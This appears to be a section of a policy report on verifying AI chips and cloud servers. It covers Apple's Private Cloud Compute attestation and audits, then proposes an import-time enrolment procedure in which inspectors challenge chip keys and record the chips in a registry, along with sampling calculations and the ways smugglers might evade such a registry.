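The public may read EY's report but not rely on it. EY intends it for Apple, members of Apple's programme for security researchers, and Apple's business customers. Apple says it issues a new report every quarter, covering the previous 12 months, but the reports can appear late. The opinion in EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025) covers the year to July 2025 and is dated February 4, 2026, six months after the period ended.

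DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, has taken a more active role in Google's cloud. In June 2026 it announced a service to verify Google's infrastructure independently, complementing Google's own attestation (DigiCert, 2026). InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes DigiCert as a neutral root of trust. A customer's software could require DigiCert's statement as well as Google's. How much assurance this adds depends on whether DigiCert examines the servers or relies on Google's records of them.

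### Changes in 2026

In both EY reports, Apple uses almost the same words to describe how it admits its own servers. The larger change came in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside them.

Apple did not design these chips and does not own the buildings, so a statement it signs about one of these servers would be a truly separate second endorsement. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, so a verifier can detect if someone later removes or rewrites an entry. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that stealing one vendor's keys is not enough to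 forge the whole attestation.

The announcement doesn't explain what Apple examines before it adds a server to the ledger, and it mentions no imaging, tamper switch or observer. According to InfoQ, Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's attestation, but Apple's own text makes a weaker claim. If Apple copied the entries from Google's inventory, the ledger would repeat any mistakes in that inventory. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the expansion adds independent hardware roots, but also more vendors and supply chains that users must trust.

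Apple said the Google Cloud servers would gradually gain the full set of protections over the summer, and promised an updated security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists changes to the guide's front page on July 7 and August 14. The July table of contents has an entry for hardware integrity but none for Google Cloud. EY's examination covered the year to April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion to Google Cloud.

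In August, tbreak reported on leaked photos of what may be a new Apple PCC server with 32 removable compute boards. The report includes no confirmation from Apple. If the photos are genuine, a faulty board would be easier to replace, but Apple would need to inspect the replacement and certify its keys before users' devices could trust it.

### What this would cost an outside inspector

*Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) compares three possible inspectors. A trusted third party is the most reliable but can't inspect every device. The organisations that use the devices often lack the engineers to inspect them. A manufacturer can do the work if it is honest and the danger comes from its suppliers. Apple's process fits the last case, and it is practical largely because Apple is the manufacturer.

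Apple can image the components before it closes the case. An outside body would need staff in many companies' factories, or it would have to open finished servers, image them and reseal them. It would also need design and manufacturing records to compare the images with. Apple has these for its own server, but an outside body would need them for every model from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others, including each board revision and permitted substitute part. Mehta (2020), a review of ways to find tampering on circuit boards, lists automated visual inspection among the areas with open research problems.

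Apple's published accounts don't include a cost per server, but the labor can be roughly estimated. If an inspector takes two hours to open, image, compare and reseal each server, inspecting 10,000 servers would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 11 people. This excludes equipment, travel and repairs that require another inspection.

Sampling would cut the work sharply. As with the laboratory tests described earlier, a random sample of about 300 of the 10,000 servers would probably expose tampering that affected 1% of them. Inspecting that sample would take 600 hours, at two hours per server. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for AI hardware that countries could use to verify agreements, recommends that someone other than the manufacturer test a sample of the security processors and reserve expensive steps such as thorough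 imaging for a random subset of that sample.

But the inspector couldn't then honestly sign Apple's kind of certificate for the other 9,700 servers, because nobody had looked inside them. They could sign a statement about the batch, or issue one kind of certificate for the servers they imaged and another for those whose keys they only challenged.

An export regulator might not need such detailed images. Apple is looking for hidden parts that could steal data, while the regulator mainly wants to know which genuine accelerators are in which server. An inspector could record this by photographing the boards, challenging each accelerator, recording its public key and sealing the case. If this took 15 minutes per server, inspecting 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours. Detailed images would still be useful if the regulator feared that hidden hardware was forwarding challenges to chips elsewhere.

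An outside inspector would also need someone to enforce its certificates. Apple enforces its own through its devices' software, which refuses uncertified servers. A server that an outside inspector had rejected could keep working for its owner unless customers, cloud software or the law required the inspector's signature.

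## Enrolling chips at import with an inspector's own credential

Customs can hold a shipment until someone has examined it, which auditors and cloud customers cannot do. During the hold, an inspector could check each chip's key, sign a statement about the chip, and record the chip in a registry under a named owner. Any chip missing from the registry would then be suspect wherever it was found.

No published design appears to give a customs service, or an inspection company working for one, its own signing key for AI chips. Researchers have proposed chip registries since 2023, and hardware engineers have separately specified how someone other than the maker can certify a key inside a chip. This report combines the two into the enrolment procedure below.

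### Proposals for a chip registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would pick a random sample of a company's chips and examine logs of what each had computed. A company could cheat by leaving chips off the list that inspectors sample from, so the proposal also includes a directory of who owns each chip.

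The directory would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced chips, so monitors could count their output. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next one took over. When the chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique ID to that owner, who would report any later sale or damage. The random inspections would also test whether the directory was accurate.

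Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors might check such records with methods from nuclear treaties. Each country would report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip to an international organisation. Chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Because an operator could claim that a missing chip had left the day before, Baker suggests a minimum stay between arrival and departure. Inspectors would also count the chips in server rooms and watch the exits, in case someone moved undeclared chips to avoid inspection. Baker presents this scheme as an illustration and does not recommend it.

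All of this depends on a chip identifier that nobody can copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that "basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust". They suggest using a private key or a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead. A PUF is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. They think governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in under a year, and secure chip identities in one to three years. Both estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Many AI chips can already prove their identity in some way, but it is unclear how well they would resist a government trying to cheat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists hard-to-spoof chip IDs as an unsolved problem.

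A government that distrusts a chip's maker may not trust the chip even if its key is secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any feature built into a chip. A maker could design a chip that answers challenges correctly but misreports everything else. Inspectors could scan the chip's circuits and compare them with the design files, but the paper lists that comparison as an unsolved research problem.

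In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a registry for AI chips that have an added security processor, which can prove or enforce compliance with rules. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still had the chip and that nobody had tampered with it. The registry would also cover data centres, chip factories and some chip-making machines, because a list of chips alone would miss any that were never registered. For chips already sold, they would start with a census based on the makers' records. They think the scheme could do without a registry only if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if nobody worried about the misuse of ordinary chips.

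In these proposals, a chip's first entry comes from its maker or its owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also proposes registering chips at manufacture, warns that without routine checks such systems "risk becoming symbolic rather than operational". A border inspector, who has the chip in hand and no stake in the sale, could make one of those checks. The inspection would also come before the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks based on reply times work only after that point, so they miss a diversion during shipping or storage.

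### From the declaration to the registry

Suppose an importer brings 1,000 accelerator cards into a country that requires enrolment. For each card the inspector examines, the procedure might run as follows:

1. **Declaration:** Before the cards arrive, the importer declares their model and serial numbers, the buyer and the delivery address. The maker separately sends the inspection body the public key that it certified for each serial number.
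2. **Selection:** Once the importer can no longer change the declaration, the inspector picks serial numbers at random and finds those cards in the shipment.
3. **Bench test:** The inspector installs a card in a test computer that belongs to the inspection body and has no outside connection, and powers it up.
4. **Challenge:** The computer reads the card's certificates, checks them against its own copy of the maker's root and sends a fresh random number. The inspector verifies the signed answer and compares the card's key with the one on the maker's list.
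5. **Physical record:** The inspector photographs the card and reseals the package with a numbered seal.
6. **Statement:** The inspector signs a statement that contains the card's public key, the date and place, the tests and their results, and a hash of the photographs.
7. **Registry entry:** The registry checks that neither the key nor the serial number already has an entry, and then records the card under the buyer's name.

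The declaration asks for more than product-level identifiers, which describe a type of chip. US customs raised those identifiers in its September 2026 notice. The maker should supply the list of keys, because a dishonest importer could swap in other genuine chips and list their keys. The inspector can also compare the declaration with the air waybill and the carrier's tracking data. Avellar and Grunewald recommend these documents for export audits but warn that companies can forge paperwork.

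The inspector must isolate the test computer so that a replica can't forward the challenge to a real chip elsewhere. The bench should also block wireless signals, because a replica could contain a small radio. This isolation prevents the inspector from using the maker's online service during the test to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A second computer can do that afterwards with the recorded certificates, before the inspector signs.

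The bench also needs the right software. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA GPU supplies only two of the five certificates in its chain, and the driver supplies the other three. The challenge needs no special equipment if the chip supports SPDM, the standard that Dell's iDRAC uses to check components. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) describes one pair of messages for fetching the certificate and another for the challenge.

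Some cards will fail to start. A few may have manufacturing faults, but a dead card looks much like a non-working replica. The inspector should hold these cards until the maker has examined them, because smugglers could otherwise pass off replicas as faulty cards.

The physical record could include a measurement of the chip as well as photographs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a way to recognise a previously measured GPU without a key from its maker, by timing how long each of its processing units takes to reach different regions of its memory. The method is meant for customers who rent GPUs, but an inspector could run it on the bench and store the result. Before relying on it, the inspection body would need to know how often two chips of the same model produce similar timing patterns, and whether altered firmware could imitate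 a stored one.

The statement should separate what the inspector saw from what the importer declared. The inspector can vouch that a card with a particular key answered a challenge at the port on a particular day. The buyer's name and the delivery address come from the importer's declaration, and the inspector has no better evidence for them than anyone else who has read it.

### When a chip already has an entry

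*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a registry for newly made chips that rejects repeat registrations. Each chip's ID is a hash of the responses from several PUFs. A dishonest test facility could copy the ID while registering a chip and then use it to register a counterfeit. To guard against this, the design keeps the chip physically inside a secure module throughout registration, which is a stricter version of the isolated bench.

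An insider could play the same trick on a border registry by enrolling a replica under a stolen serial number. The registry would then reject the genuine card when it arrived, and the honest importer would look like the cheat. When a duplicate appears, inspectors should therefore examine both cards instead of just turning away the second. If the inspectors have done the challenge properly, only the genuine card will have passed it.

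A duplicate can be legitimate, for example when a company sends a card abroad for repair and brings it back, so customs should mark the card's entry when it leaves. Two countries with separate registries would also need to compare keys, or a card could have a current entry in both.

### Phone registration in Pakistan and Turkey

Pakistan and Turkey already register mobile phones at import. Every phone has a 15-digit number, called an IMEI, which it reports to the network. Both countries require people who bring in a phone from abroad to register its IMEI and pay the tax due. Mobile networks block phones still unregistered after a grace period.

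The weakness is that someone with the right tools can rewrite the IMEI on some phones, so a trader can avoid the tax by copying a registered phone's IMEI into a smuggled one. The network operator may notice two phones using the same valid IMEI, but can't tell from the number which phone is the original, and blocking the number would also cut off the honest owner.

A chip registry that held only serial numbers would have the same problem. If it also held public keys, an inspector could use a challenge to tell the copy from the original.

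Phone registries are easier to enforce, however. A phone is of little use without a network, so network operators see almost every phone and can cut off unregistered ones. A data centre can run AI chips without connecting them to anyone who checks the registry. A duplicate or unregistered chip could work for years unless an inspector came or the law required its owner to answer challenges online.

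### Signing for the maker's key or adding a new one

In the procedure above, the inspector's statement refers to the key that the maker put in the chip. This would work with an H100 today. However, as in the earlier example of the hospital's server, it gives no protection if a thief copied the private key beforehand.

A new key made from a secret added at the border would protect against that thief. It helps if the chip can also store the inspector's certificate and present it on request. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (version 1.4, 2025), published by the industry body DMTF, provides numbered certificate slots for this. Slot 0 normally holds the maker's certificates.

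A worked-out procedure exists for the Caliptra security block. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* makes slot 0 permanent and read-only for the maker. By default, it leaves slot 1 unused, gives slot 2 to the owner and gives slot 3 to a tenant who rents the device. An owner fills slot 2 as follows:

1. The owner challenges the device, using the maker's certificate in slot 0.
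2. The owner asks the device for a certificate request for its owner-specific key, and includes a fresh random number.
3. The device's firmware returns the request in an envelope that it signs with another of its keys.
4. The owner checks the request and signs a certificate for the new key.
5. The owner writes the certificate to slot 2 and reads it back to confirm.

The envelope corrects a weakness in the standard SPDM request, which is signed only with the new key. According to the Open Compute Project draft that Caliptra follows, such a request shows that someone holds the new key but not that the key is in this device. The envelope adds a signature from an older key that the verifier already trusts. A thief who stole that key could sign an envelope around a key of their own, but they would also have to get a doctored card onto the inspector's isolated bench.

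Some of Caliptra's keys depend on the firmware, so an update changes the key and the certificate no longer matches. The Open Compute Project treats this as useful, because a matching key shows that the firmware hasn't changed. But an inspector who certified such a key for a registry would have to visit again after every update. It would be better to certify the key that Caliptra derives from its factory secret and the owner's fuses, which firmware updates don't change.

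None of the slots is meant for a customs inspector. The inspector could ask to use the owner's slot, but the owner could later replace the certificate. Replacing it would do limited harm if the registry had a copy, because the key would still be in the chip. A future version of the scheme could assign the unused slot to an inspector and give the inspector permission to write there. The CHIPS Alliance warns that without controls on who can write to the slots, an attacker could install false certificates, fill a slot to keep out its rightful user, or wear out the memory by writing to it repeatedly.

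NVIDIA's published documents show no way to do any of this on its current hardware. NVIDIA (2025) lists supported SPDM commands for reading certificates and answering challenges, but none for writing a certificate. NVIDIA's devices use version 1.1 of the protocol, while Caliptra's procedure needs version 1.3 or later. NVIDIA stores its own certificate chain in slot 0, and its *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* states that no other slot works on one family of network processors.

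This could change, since the contributors to the Open Compute Project draft include an NVIDIA engineer and people from AMD, Google and Broadcom. But the draft isn't finished, and its section on writing the certificate to the device contains little more than the name of the command.

The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the inspector enrolled the chip on an isolated bench.

| Situation | Inspector signs for the maker's key | Inspector certifies a key made with a new secret |
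|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the factory secret before import | The thief's copy passes | The thief's copy fails |
| The maker gave two chips the same key | Both chips pass | Only the enrolled chip passes |
| The maker's firmware leaks the chip's keys | A copy passes | A copy passes |
| Someone moves the chip to another country | The chip passes | The chip passes |
| The chip is a current NVIDIA GPU | Possible | No published method |

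As the third row shows, the scheme still depends on the maker's firmware, which reads the new secret, derives the key, signs the envelope and controls who may write to a slot. An inspector who distrusted that firmware would gain little from a new key, because the firmware could send a copy of the key to someone else. For now, a border inspector would have to sign an endorsement of the maker's key and rely on the physical record to distinguish the chip from a copy.

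### How many cards to test

At 20 minutes per card, one inspector would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to test all 1,000 cards, so customs would probably test a sample.

Suppose 2% of the shipment, or 20 cards, are replicas. As in the warehouse example, the chance that *n* random tests find at least one replica is 1 − 0.98^*n*. This chance reaches 95% at about 149 tests, which would take about 50 hours. The formula assumes a very large shipment. With 1,000 cards and no card tested twice, 138 tests are enough.

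The chance of finding a replica depends much more on the share of replicas than on the size of the shipment. If only 0.1% of a large shipment were replicas, 149 tests would find one 14% of the time. Baker calculates that if there were 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide and a violation involved 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding one of them. If the violation involved 10,000 chips, they would have to examine about 580,000.

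A rule that fixes the share of cards to test can therefore be very unreliable for small shipments. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one in 1,000 finished devices at the factory, which would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. At the border, the same rate would mean testing one card from this shipment, with a 2% chance of finding a replica.

The arithmetic also holds only if the chips are picked independently. Many accelerators arrive in servers with eight chips each, so an inspector could reach 149 chips by opening 19 servers, which could be enough if the replicas were spread evenly among the servers. But a smuggler is more likely to replace whole servers, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme. If 2% of the servers were replicas, opening 19 would find one only 32% of the time. The inspector would need to test about 149 servers, although one chip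 from each might be enough.

If all 149 cards pass, the inspector can say that a shipment with 2% replicas would probably have failed. The inspector can't sign for the other 851 cards, because nobody has challenged them and, if the shipment contained ten replicas, all 149 tested cards would still pass about 20% of the time. The registry should list the 851 as declared but not examined, with the keys from the maker's list. Their owner could move them to the examined group later by answering a challenge in the data centre, where an inspector can see that the cards are there.

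If the registry gave all 1,000 cards the same status, a replica outside the sample would receive an official endorsement and be more trusted than if customs had never inspected the shipment. If even one card in the sample is a replica, the inspector should test the whole shipment.

### Resale, repair and scrapping

An entry made at the port starts to go out of date once the chips leave. The buyer could confirm delivery by having the cards answer a challenge at the data centre and checking their location. After that, random inspections or return requests could test whether the chips were still there.

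In a lawful resale, the seller and the buyer would both report the transfer, and the registry would challenge the chip at its new address. *ICtoken* (2024) describes a chip registry that records this kind of history. A company enrols a chip and transfers it to a second company, which records that it has mounted the chip on a circuit board and then sells the board to a distributor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which gives an honest seller a good reason to report the sale promptly. A seller who has shipped chips to a forbidden buyer will still not report it, in the hope that no inspector asks to see the chips.

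Repairs need at least two entries. If the maker replaces a faulty card, the new card has a different key and needs its own enrolment. The faulty card's entry should stay open until the maker confirms that it has received the card. The server maker may also need to sign a delta certificate for the change.

Scrapping is the easiest stage to abuse, because an owner could report a working chip as dead and sell it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for verified decommissioning, like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete.

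None of these measures works if the owner hands over the wrong chip. A dead chip can't answer a challenge, so its key no longer identifies it. An owner could peel the label off a working H100, put it on a broken one bought as scrap, and deliver the broken one for destruction. The photographs from the port would be the best evidence of which chip was delivered, if they showed marks on the chip's own package and not just the label. Many of the 851 cards that the inspector skipped would have no such photographs. For those cards, the registry could require owners to hand them to an inspector while they still work, or accept some uncertainty about the ones that fail without warning.

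### Ways around the registry

A smuggler who never declares a chip avoids enrolling it. The registry also omits chips that a country makes for itself and chips that arrived before the rule began. Shavit estimated in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might not be able to find.

The maker's records could expose some of these gaps. If a maker has certified a million keys and the national registries together contain 950,000 of them, 50,000 chips are unsold, destroyed or missing. The maker could account for its own stock and returns, which would leave a list of keys to look for. If an inspector or a cloud customer later received an answer signed with one of those keys, they would know that the chip had bypassed enrolment, but they would never receive one from a chip in a closed military data centre.

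Enrolment doesn't stop a chip from being moved later with its key, so the inspector's statement doesn't prove that the chip is still in the country. An inspection body could make its statements expire after, say, six months, so that owners would have to bring the chips back for a challenge or accept a visit. Shorter periods would expose a diversion sooner but cost more.

A corrupt inspector can sign for cards that never arrived by using the genuine serial numbers and keys on the maker's list. The registry could make this harder by choosing the random numbers for each challenge and storing the signed answers. The inspector would then need a chip that holds the right key, though an accomplice could forward the challenge to a chip abroad. Customs could also assign inspectors to shipments at random, much as Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing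 facilities. Each inspector should have a separate signing key, so that the registry can withdraw one person's statements without cancelling everyone's.

The harder case is an importing country that doesn't want its customs service to find diverted chips, since it may welcome the profitable trade in them. An American regulator might then give the customs service's signature little weight and ask for one from an inspection company accredited by the United States, but the importing country could refuse to let that company into its ports. The customs service and the company could also inspect together, each signing for what its own staff saw, which would at least prevent either from enrolling a chip alone.

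A maker might issue two chips with the same key, by accident or on purpose. If both went through enrolment, the registry would reject the second, and challenging both at the same moment would confirm that two separate chips shared the key. If the maker instead sent one chip to a declared buyer and the other to a secret buyer, only the first would be enrolled, and its registry entry would look normal. Anyone who challenged the secret chip would take it for the enrolled one. An inspector with both chips could tell them apart by their physical records, but would first need a reason to look for the second chip.
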